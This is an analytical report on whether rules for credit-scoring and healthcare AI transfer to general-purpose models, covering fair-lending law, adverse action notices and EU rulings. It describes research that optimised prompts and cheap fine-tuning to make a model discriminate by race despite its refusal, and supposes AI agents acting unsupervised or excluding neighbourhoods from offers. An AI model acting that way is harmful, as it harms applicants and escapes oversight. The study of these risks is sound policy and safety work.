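# Can the regulation of narrow AI in finance and healthcare guide the governance of general-purpose AI?

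## The argument and the systems it compares

Banks, insurers and hospitals have for years used statistical and machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which patient needs attention first. Laws on discrimination, explanation, testing and product approval govern those decisions, and regulators have seen enough of these systems fail to know roughly what their weak points are. Newer systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are used across industries, and the same model can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. Some of the companies that build these models hope to build systems that could do most of the mental work people do. The question is whether experience with the older systems can guide the governance of the newer ones. In this report, "transfer" means using a rule, a method or a lesson from one kind of AI to govern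 another.

Some would adapt existing rules. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, said in 2024 that federal regulators were not "seeking to reinvent the wheel", though she also saw new issues, and the American Bankers Association pointed to banks' existing "mature governance framework", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department seeks comment on AI use in financial services* (2024). Others want entirely new laws and institutions because they regard general-purpose AI as a new class of technology. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example a 2023 essay by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

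### A model with one task

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default can train a model on records of old loans. Each record holds what the bank knew on the day of the application (income, existing debts, missed payments) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which the bank added once the loan had ended. A training program adjusts the weight a formula gives to each fact until the formula's output is as close as possible to the labels. Computer scientists call this supervised learning, which *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) defines for lawmakers as learning a function from labelled pairs of input and output. The finished model uses an application to produce a single number, the estimated chance of default. The bank picks a cut-off and refuses applicants who score above it.

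Before it relies on the model, the bank tests it on a holdout set, which is a group of cases kept out of the training. Suppose the bank held back 20,000 loans, of which 1,000 ended in default. The model flags 1,500 loans as bad, and 900 of those did default. It has caught 90 per cent of the defaults, but two in five of its warnings were false, and the bank would have refused loans to 600 good borrowers if it had acted on them. The model is right in 96.5 per cent of cases, but a formula that approved everybody would be right in 95 per cent. An outside examiner does much the same arithmetic, and with the same records and the same model should get the same answer as the bank. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's single task, which gives the test an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and lets different testers reproduce each other's results.

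A system that somebody built and tested for one defined task in this way is task-specific AI, or narrow AI.

### General-purpose and AGI-like systems

A language model is trained without labels like the bank's. Its developer hides words in an enormous body of text and trains the model to supply them. The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. Engineers call this method self-supervision. The resulting model can summarise a contract, debug a program or read a loan file without separate training for each job. Users steer it by prompting (typing an instruction) or by fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples). A bank that wanted its default-prediction model to spot fraud would usually have to build a new one, whereas a general model needs only a new prompt. Wang and colleagues still count a general model as general-purpose after somebody has fine-tuned it for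 a single prediction task.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a general-purpose AI model by this breadth. Under Article 3(63), as quoted by the European Commission, such a model "displays significant generality" and can do many different kinds of task well, however its maker brings it to market. The Act also distinguishes the model from AI systems built with it (Recital 97, on artificialintelligenceact.eu). For example, a company might build the same model into a chatbot and a loan-processing product.

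The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how general it is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as an indicator of a general-purpose model that it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and can generate language, or images or video from text. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather falls outside the definition, however much computation went into training it.

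An AGI-like system is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work and can act with little supervision. Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures ten equally weighted abilities with tests adapted from human psychology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that this approach excludes autonomous action and leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies.

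Autonomy needs a separate measure from generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and treat the two as separate dimensions. A driverless taxi, for example, is quite autonomous but can only drive, while a plain chatbot can discuss almost anything but does nothing until someone types. AI agents, which are systems (usually built on a general-purpose model) that take actions through software tools, begin to combine autonomy with generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure such systems, suggests that researchers disagree about how closely autonomy is tied to capability. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive with progress towards AGI, while Feng and colleagues argue that developers can design autonomy independently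 of capability. If Feng and colleagues are right, a company could release a very capable system that must wait for a person's approval before each action, and a regulator could require this restriction.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same systems, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains, so in US government documents it does not mean AI that surpasses people.

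### The argument in premises

The case for transfer becomes easier to examine as four premises:

1. AI systems in finance and healthcare failed in known ways.
2. Regulators found tools that detect or limit those failures.
3. General-purpose systems share the features that made the tools necessary.
4. General-purpose systems also share the features that made the tools workable.

If all four hold, the tools should work on general-purpose AI as well, perhaps with some adjustment.

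Premise 3 is fairly easy to accept. As Schuett points out, a model that learns from records of past human behaviour can reproduce the prejudices in those records, whether or not the learning is supervised. Its inner workings are hard to interpret, and one faulty version can affect many people before anyone notices a pattern. All of this was true of the loan model and is, if anything, more true of a language model.

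Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, as the holdout test shows. The bank could run that test because it had records of finished loans with known outcomes. People bring a general assistant tax questions, medical symptoms and broken software. Those its mistakes would hurt need someone to test it beforehand just as much as the bank's applicants did. But no set of held-back cases can represent everything people might ask, and for many answers no later event will show whether the answer was right. Evaluators therefore fall back on tests of broad abilities such as reasoning, often in multiple-choice form. Wang and colleagues, who list the difficulty of evaluation among four differences between narrow and general-purpose AI, call the link between such scores and real tasks "often quite tenuous". Abilities can also be very uneven within one model, so a good result in one area can be poor evidence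 about another. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, a leading model of 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken, it got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

So for this tool, premise 3 is true and premise 4 is false, or at least badly weakened. The assistant still needs checking, but it doesn't follow that the bank's way of checking will be enough.

The answer will often be less clear-cut than that. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rismani and colleagues, who applied two methods of hazard analysis from aviation and medical devices to machine-learning projects. The methods revealed hazards, but they needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. This partial transfer suggests judging premise 4 one tool at a time.

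Premise 2 can fail too. Suppose hospital software passed its maker's tests and then missed the patients it was meant to find. A regulator who copied those tests for language models would copy their weakness, even if language models resembled hospital software in every relevant way.

### What made the tools workable

Sector rules tend to rely on five conditions. They are the test of premise 4.

- A stated task. A program that reads breast scans for signs of cancer has one job, so a tester knows what a right answer would be.
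- Measurable outcomes. A loan ends in repayment or default, and the bank's books show which.
- An accountable operator. The insurer that turns down a claim has a name, a licence and a supervisor with powers over it.
- A system that behaves in use as it did in tests. A fixed scoring formula gives the same application the same score in June as it gave in January.
- Harm that somebody can correct afterwards. A driver whom a faulty model overcharged for car insurance can get the money back.

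Task-specific systems never met these conditions perfectly. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can measure outcomes only for those it accepted. A fixed formula can become inaccurate when a recession changes the borrowers. In healthcare, compensation cannot undo the harm of a missed cancer. The fair question is therefore whether general-purpose AI falls clearly further short of the conditions than these systems did in practice.

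Different tools also depend on different conditions. The holdout test needs a stated task, a measurable outcome and stable behaviour, but it would work even if nobody could say who was legally responsible for the model. A right to compensation needs an accountable operator and a harm that money can repair, but it can function without any advance test. If general-purpose AI does not meet one of these conditions, only the tools that depend on it stop working.

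### Three targets of transfer

Whether a rule for narrow AI transfers to general-purpose AI depends largely on what it would govern. It might apply to a general model doing an existing job in finance or healthcare, such as a language model that scores loans, to a company that develops general models, or to an AGI-like system that acts with little supervision. An argument for transfer can hold for the loan-scoring model and fail for the AGI-like system, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

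A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications has itself restored most of the five conditions, because it has defined the task, will see who repays, and answers to the same supervisor. Wang and colleagues accept that general-purpose AI in hiring, lending and housing raises the same regulatory concerns as task-specific AI. Stable behaviour is the doubtful condition, because a new prompt or further fine-tuning can change how the same model handles what looks like the same task. The bank would have to test the whole system, including the prompt, and retest it after each change.

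Governments already use this route. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 25 of the 101 legal and policy instruments in its scope govern a single sector, and that these contain 97 of the 382 provisions it counted. Among the financial instruments, Israel's rests on anti-money-laundering law, the United Arab Emirates' on consumer protection and Korea's on ordinary bank supervision. The paper tentatively suggests that the body of law behind a guidance note may matter less than the relationship between the supervisor and the firm. If so, the effect of these instruments depends largely on having an accountable operator.

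Rules for developers have to address a different kind of risk. Kierans and colleagues follow the EU AI Act in calling a system "high-risk" when its use is dangerous, as with a program that ranks job candidates. "Systemic risk" comes from the capabilities of the underlying model and can arise before anyone has put the model to a particular use. At that stage, regulators have no single task to test and no loan book to consult, but they can examine the company, and only a few companies build the largest models. Tools that examine how an organisation behaves, including its records, its outside reviewers and its handling of bad news, therefore seem more promising here than tools that measure accuracy at one job. Kierans and colleagues argue for such tools from the experience of nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. In their nuclear case, however, formal compliance in Japan before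 the Fukushima disaster of 2011 coexisted with what the researchers Juraku and Sugawara called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and an AI developer could also complete all the required paperwork while overlooking such knowledge.

Premise 4 is hardest to defend for the AGI-like system. If a hospital told such a system to improve the hospital's finances and left it alone for a month, it might rewrite bills, bargain with insurers and alter letters to patients. Nobody would have listed those tasks in advance, let alone tested them, and the system's effects would be hard to separate from everything else that happened that month. The hospital would remain legally responsible, but its staff might learn of a decision only after the system had carried it out. Some of the harm might be irreversible, and Wang and colleagues concede that remedies after the fact may be inadequate for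 catastrophic or irreversible damage. Schuett finds a similar difficulty in drafting laws. Lawmakers can write a precise rule for facial recognition by naming the application, but this achieves less for AGI, which is defined by its generality. He doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough for a statute, and suggests that rules name particular dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance.

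Even here, one tool from narrow AI may carry over. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take the scale that engineers use to grade self-driving cars, which starts at no automation, and adapt it to AI agents in general. A regulator could use it to decide how much oversight an agent needs, asking for more checks as the agent's independence grows. But the regulator would also need a way to test whether the agent is safe at that level of independence, and the car industry's tests are designed for driving.

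## Credit scoring and unequal treatment

Lending is a good place to start testing premise 4 because it comes closer to meeting all five conditions than most uses of AI do. Lending regulators also have decades of practice in measuring whether one group is treated worse than another, a harm that people fear from every kind of AI.

### The Apple Card investigation

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple credit card, Apple Card, in August 2019. Goldman decided who got one and set the credit limits, using a statistical model that let successful applicants start spending right away. In November the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. PaymentsJournal reported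 that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's. Within days Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). According to the report, its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants, and obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They then ran a regression, which estimates the difference in outcome associated with one factor, such as sex, when other recorded factors are equal. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They found no policy of giving women lower limits, and Goldman could explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department by citing lawful factors such as credit score,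 debts, income and missed payments.

Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same terms. Lenders look at each person's own record, however, and the records of these couples often differed. One spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards while the other held a single card. The Department concluded that it had no evidence of unlawful discrimination. It did criticise Goldman for poor customer service and for making customers wait six months before they could appeal a limit. (Later federal penalties over the card, described in the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, punished misleading statements about a payment plan and refunds.)

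This finding does not show that the card was equally good for women and men. The regression compared people with similar credit records, and the Department warned that such records reflect the effects of past discrimination. For example, payday lenders often report unpaid loans but not repaid ones, so borrowing from them can damage a customer's credit score but not improve it. Lenders may still lawfully use the score. The Department did not publish the size of the differences it estimated or the full list of factors it controlled for, so outsiders cannot check the calculation.

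### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from the 1970s, forbids lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other characteristics. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of violation. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a forbidden characteristic, as when a bank gives women lower limits because they are women. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others. For example, a bank might refuse everyone with less than five years of credit history. If women in its market tend to have shorter histories, it will reject a larger share of women than of men.

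For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test". A lender could break the law without intending to if its practice disadvantaged a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. The condition about less unequal means is important for statistical models because an analyst can change a model's inputs and look for a version that predicts default about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

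The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, removed the effects test from the regulation in a final rule of 22 April 2026. An executive order of April 2025 had directed federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026). In its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB says the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July. It still forbids lenders to use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or sex, but only if they intend to favour or disadvantage people by it.

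Two lawsuits challenge the change. Two non-profit groups and two companies that sell fairness analysis to lenders filed the first in Washington in May. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* explains that the two sides disagree about how to read the Act's wording. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other statutes, and that the old regulation relied on legislative history instead. The plaintiffs reply that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that the Supreme Court treated the same words as covering effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until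 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court and that the CFPB may well win there. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

Other laws still allow some disparate-impact claims. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, written by consumer advocates who oppose the change, points out that mortgage applicants can still bring them under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulations on such claims, but that would not overturn the Court's decision. Several states, including New York, also have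 laws that may cover disparate impact in ordinary consumer credit. A New Yorker could therefore try to challenge a credit card model's unequal effects under state law, but someone in a state without such a law would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

All this complicates premise 2, that regulators found tools that work. The statistical methods are as good as they were in 2025, but the federal agency no longer demands that lenders use them for much of American lending.

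### Why the measures conflict

Even a regulator with full powers would have to choose what to measure. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants in group A and 20 per cent in group B would default. A model refuses 60 per cent of the future defaulters in each group, and half of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
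|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Defaulters refused | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers refused | 60 | 120 |
| Applicants approved | 880 (88%) | 760 (76%) |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 6.7% | 15% |

The approval rate in B is 0.86 times the rate in A. This passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines that a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. The model also catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and its refusals are equally likely to be correct. Yet a person in B who would have repaid is more than twice as likely to be refused as a person in A who would have repaid.

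The gap follows from the arithmetic. Call the default rate *p*, the share of defaulters the model catches *c*, and the share of refusals that are correct *v*. The model refuses *cp* of all applicants correctly. Since these make up a share *v* of its refusals, it refuses *cp*(1 − *v*)/*v* of all applicants wrongly. Dividing by the share of applicants who would repay, 1 − *p*, gives the share of good borrowers it refuses:

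*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*

If *c* and *v* are the same in both groups, *f* must rise with *p*, unless the model never refuses a good borrower or catches no defaulters. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict whether offenders will be arrested again. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). In lending terms, they set three conditions: a score of 20 per cent means a 20 per cent chance of default in both groups, the average score among defaulters is the same in both groups, and so is the average score among repayers. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal default rates or it predicts perfectly.

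The bank could bring *f* in group B down to 6.7 per cent, but only by changing *v* or the share of defaulters it catches. If it kept *v* at one half, it would catch only 27 per cent of B's defaulters. To keep catching 60 per cent of them, it would need 69 per cent of its refusals in B to be correct, against 50 per cent in A, so it would have to demand stronger evidence before refusing someone in B. Setting a separate cut-off for each group would do this if the model were accurate enough, but deciding by group membership is disparate treatment.

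Lenders make a version of this complaint in court. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in 2026 to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The arithmetic gives this argument some force against a rule that required equal error rates, but less against the old effects test, which depended only on whether a less unequal practice would serve the business as well. A bank can often look for such a practice by changing the inputs for all applicants.

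None of this depends on how the model works inside. A language model that approves loans faces the same trade-off as a scoring formula.

### Loan applications given to language models

Researchers have tested language models by giving them pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's race. The method comes from field experiments in which people sent employers matching résumés under different names. It is easier to use on software because the tester can submit the same file twice, changing only that one detail.

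Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) made 1,500 such pairs of mortgage applications for *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft. Both are Bank of England researchers writing in their own names. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan amount, location and ratio of loan to property value, but one carried a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The researchers used Google's Gemma 3, a fairly small model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and required it to answer only "approve" or "deny". It approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in just 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one, which is about what chance would produce. Two other small models also showed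 no gap.

The researchers then recorded the numbers the model uses to represent each application partway through its calculation, and averaged the difference between the two versions across pairs. Adding a large multiple of this average difference to 32 applications that Gemma had approved under white-associated names turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. Shifting refused applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. The model therefore still contained information linked to race that could change its decisions, although its ordinary answers showed no sign of it.

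No bank would alter a model's internal numbers like this in normal business, so the experiment shows a weakness but does not measure harm to borrowers. Changing the prompt is a more realistic danger. Gemma refused a direct request to reject Black applicants, but Tripathy and Buckmann had a second model search for instructions that would create a racial gap in approvals without mentioning race. They tested the results on 500 pairs that the search had not used. In the most damaging of four runs, Gemma approved 37.6 per cent of applications with white-associated names and 10 per cent of those with Black-associated names. In the weakest run, the figures were 19.6 and 17.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on 500 pairs, which cost less than a dollar in computing, also produced a strong bias.

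There is less evidence that prompting can reduce a gap. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) explicitly described mortgage applicants as white or Black and asked models to recommend an interest rate. With a simple prompt, the recommended rate differed by race in 51 per cent of cases in one comparison. Adding financial facts such as the loan amount and the loan-to-value ratio to the prompt generally made the differences smaller and rarer. This suggests that race affects a model's recommendations less when the model has better information, but it does not show that telling a model to be fair would work.

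Results also vary between models. In a larger experiment on hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each model 24,024 pairs of résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 and 0.70 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Because the direction of the bias differed between models, a bank that upgrades its model cannot assume that its last audit is still valid.

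Paired tests hold the credit record fixed, so they can detect a penalty for a name, but they cannot show whether the model puts too much weight on something in the record that one group more often lacks. A language model could therefore show no gap in a paired test and still have a large disparate impact on real applicants. The Apple Card regression has the same limitation.

The new federal rule makes the distinction more important. If a lender searched for a harmful prompt, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, and used it to turn away Black applicants, that would still be intentional discrimination. If an employee wrote a similar prompt with no such purpose, the Fair Housing Act might still apply to a mortgage, but for a credit card there would be no violation to enforce under the CFPB's reading of the law.

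### From decisions to conversation

An approval ratio requires a decision and a group label for every applicant. Calculating the share of good borrowers refused also requires repayment outcomes, which the bank has to estimate for people it turned away. A paired test does not need outcomes or real applicants, but it requires a decision and a detail that the tester can change.

A general model that approves mortgages supplies all of these, including the group labels, because US law requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race and ethnicity. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) used these labels to study 2,067,993 applications from a single year. Labels are scarcer for other loans because Regulation B limits what lenders may ask, so analysts often have to guess a person's group from a name and address. In practice, a bank is more likely to have a language model read documents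 and pass what it finds to a conventional scoring model. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict default less well from tables of figures. The bank can still test the final decision. For this use, the transfer largely succeeds, provided that the bank tests the model together with its prompt.

Suppose two customers with different names ask a chatbot whether to apply for a mortgage this year or wait. One gets a more encouraging answer, and the other gets a fuller account of the risks. A tester can see the difference but has to judge which customer was worse served. The exchange produces no approval rate to compare or repayment to check. The developer usually doesn't know either customer's race and may never learn what they did next.

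One way to test for unequal treatment in an open-ended task is to count a single outcome. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked models to write an email telling a named job applicant the result of an application, and measured how often the email was an acceptance. In many settings the models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones. But the ranking of the groups changed with the wording of the request, and counting acceptances doesn't capture other differences between the emails, such as a colder tone.

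Testers can also vary more than names. For a loan-approval task, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a language model to rewrite each application in two versions, one with a chosen concept clearly present and one without it. The aim was to find influences on a decision that models do not mention. The result depends on the rewriting model changing nothing else, and the test still needs a loan decision at the end.

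Other evaluators treat bias as a general property of a model and test for it with set questions. Like the ability tests that Wang and colleagues criticise, these questions seldom resemble real use. Inspecting the model's internal numbers might eventually avoid this problem. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend doing so alongside tests of output, but the standard tool they used to pick out recognisable concepts inside a model found none that corresponded to race. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) warns more generally that the design of an audit can affect its result about as much as demographic bias does.

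Regulation B's ban on discouraging applicants on grounds such as race or sex suits conversation better than these measures do, because it requires neither a decision nor a repayment record. A bank's chatbot that told a customer she was unlikely to get a loan because of her national origin could break the rule before she had applied. The old version also covered "acts or practices", which, Rouzer notes, had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black neighbourhoods. According to NCLC, the April rule limits the ban to statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms on those grounds. An AI agent running a bank's advertising could keep its offers away from a neighbourhood without making any such statement. The approval ratio would not reveal this either, because people who never saw the offers would not be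 among the applicants.

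## Giving reasons for automated decisions

Statistics on approval rates don't explain why a particular applicant was refused. American and European law both entitle refused applicants to reasons, and credit agencies and lenders have spent years arguing over how much they have to reveal. Language models can produce a reason for any decision, which makes them seem well suited to this duty, but it is hard to know whether the reasons they give are true.

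### Reasons from a scorecard

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires American lenders to give specific reasons to people they turn down, or to tell them how to get those reasons. Lenders must also send this letter, called an adverse action notice, when they close a customer's account or refuse to raise a credit limit. They cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of Regulation B, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", even if one of them, such as the age of the applicant's car, has no obvious connection with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

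Suppose a bank gives points for four factors and lends to anyone with at least 200. An applicant gets 150.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 55 | 60 | 95 |
| Share of card limits used | 25 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 150 | 202 | 250 |

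The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the main reasons. The bank can compare her with people who only just passed, in which case the main reasons are card use (30 points below) and length of credit history (15 below). Or it can compare her with all applicants, in which case they are missed payments (40 below) and card use (35 below). If the bank lists two reasons, she learns about her missed payments only under the second method. So even a model simple enough to work through by hand does not supply a single correct set of reasons. But both lists are accurate about the points, and an examiner can check either in a minute.

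### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

The scorecard makes this easy because the points add up. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on others. A model might refuse people who have both a short credit history and heavy card use but accept people with only one of these, so neither factor has a fixed number of points. Lenders often run a second program after the model has made a decision to estimate how much each factor contributed.

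In May 2022, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. A footnote added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

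The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a second circular, dealt with lenders that pick the closest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop she used, it would probably have to name the type of shop or goods instead of citing "purchasing history".

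The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the CFPB as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

Losing the circulars matters less in practice than it sounds, because they were statements of policy and created no legal duties. The Act still requires specific reasons, and the official interpretation still requires those reasons to match the factors the lender used, with no exception for complicated software. It would be hard to argue from that text that an opaque model excuses a false reason. The examples about professions and shops are easier to dispute, since they depended on the CFPB's view of how specific a reason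 must be. Bank supervisors also still address the issue. Under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's November 2026 framework, the ability to support adverse action notices is a factor in rating a system's risk, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

### Two European rulings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to credit scoring. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In two cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of what this means for credit scoring.

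A German lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the result.

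The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where the score plays a determining role in granting credit. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU also saw that ruling the other way would leave a loophole. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would owe the customer no explanation, and the bank would generally be unable to give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had worked out the score. After the ruling, a credit agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the GDPR's three grounds for automated decisions (necessity for a contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent). The person scored must also be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

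In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain data about her equal weight, and resisted telling her more, citing trade secrets. A Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account was false. It asked what "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision has to contain, and whether trade secrets can override the right to it.

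The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be short and clear enough for them to challenge the decision. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, nor does a description of every step of the calculation, but an explanation is still required when the calculation is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. In the scorecard example, if the bank gives 80 points to people who use less than 30 per cent of their card limits, it could tell the applicant that using less than that share would have given her a score of 205, enough to pass. An American notice could just say "share of card limits used".

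The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides what the customer may see. This arrangement could also work for AI developers, because officials can check the material without publishing it, but only if the material contains an explanation of the decision.

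### Three things called transparency

A scorecard's single sheet of points gives the applicant the reasons for the decision, documents the system for an examiner and shows exactly how the system works. People call all three transparency. They rarely need to say which they mean with a scorecard, but the distinction is important for larger models.

OQ and CK wanted reasons for individual decisions. Such reasons have to be accurate about a particular person, and she has to be able to use them.

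Documentation describes a system as a whole, including the data and tests its developers used, its intended purposes and its known faults. A developer can write hundreds of pages of it and still be unable to explain why the model rejected a particular loan application. Documentation still helps examiners, who usually want to know whether the bank chose and tested the model sensibly.

Understanding a model's internal workings means knowing which of its calculations produce which behaviour. Tripathy and Buckmann made some progress towards this with their experiment on race-related information inside a small model, but the experiment did not produce a reason they could have given to any individual applicant.

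Documentation requirements transfer most easily to general-purpose models, because a company can describe how it built a model even if nobody understands the resulting model. The legal duties in this section concern the reasons for individual decisions, which are much harder to get from a language model.

### When the model explains itself

A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. If someone asks why it recommended refusing a loan, it writes a plausible reason in the same way, and that reason need not draw on whatever produced the recommendation. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is more promising because the answer can then depend on the reasoning. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what really led to the answer.

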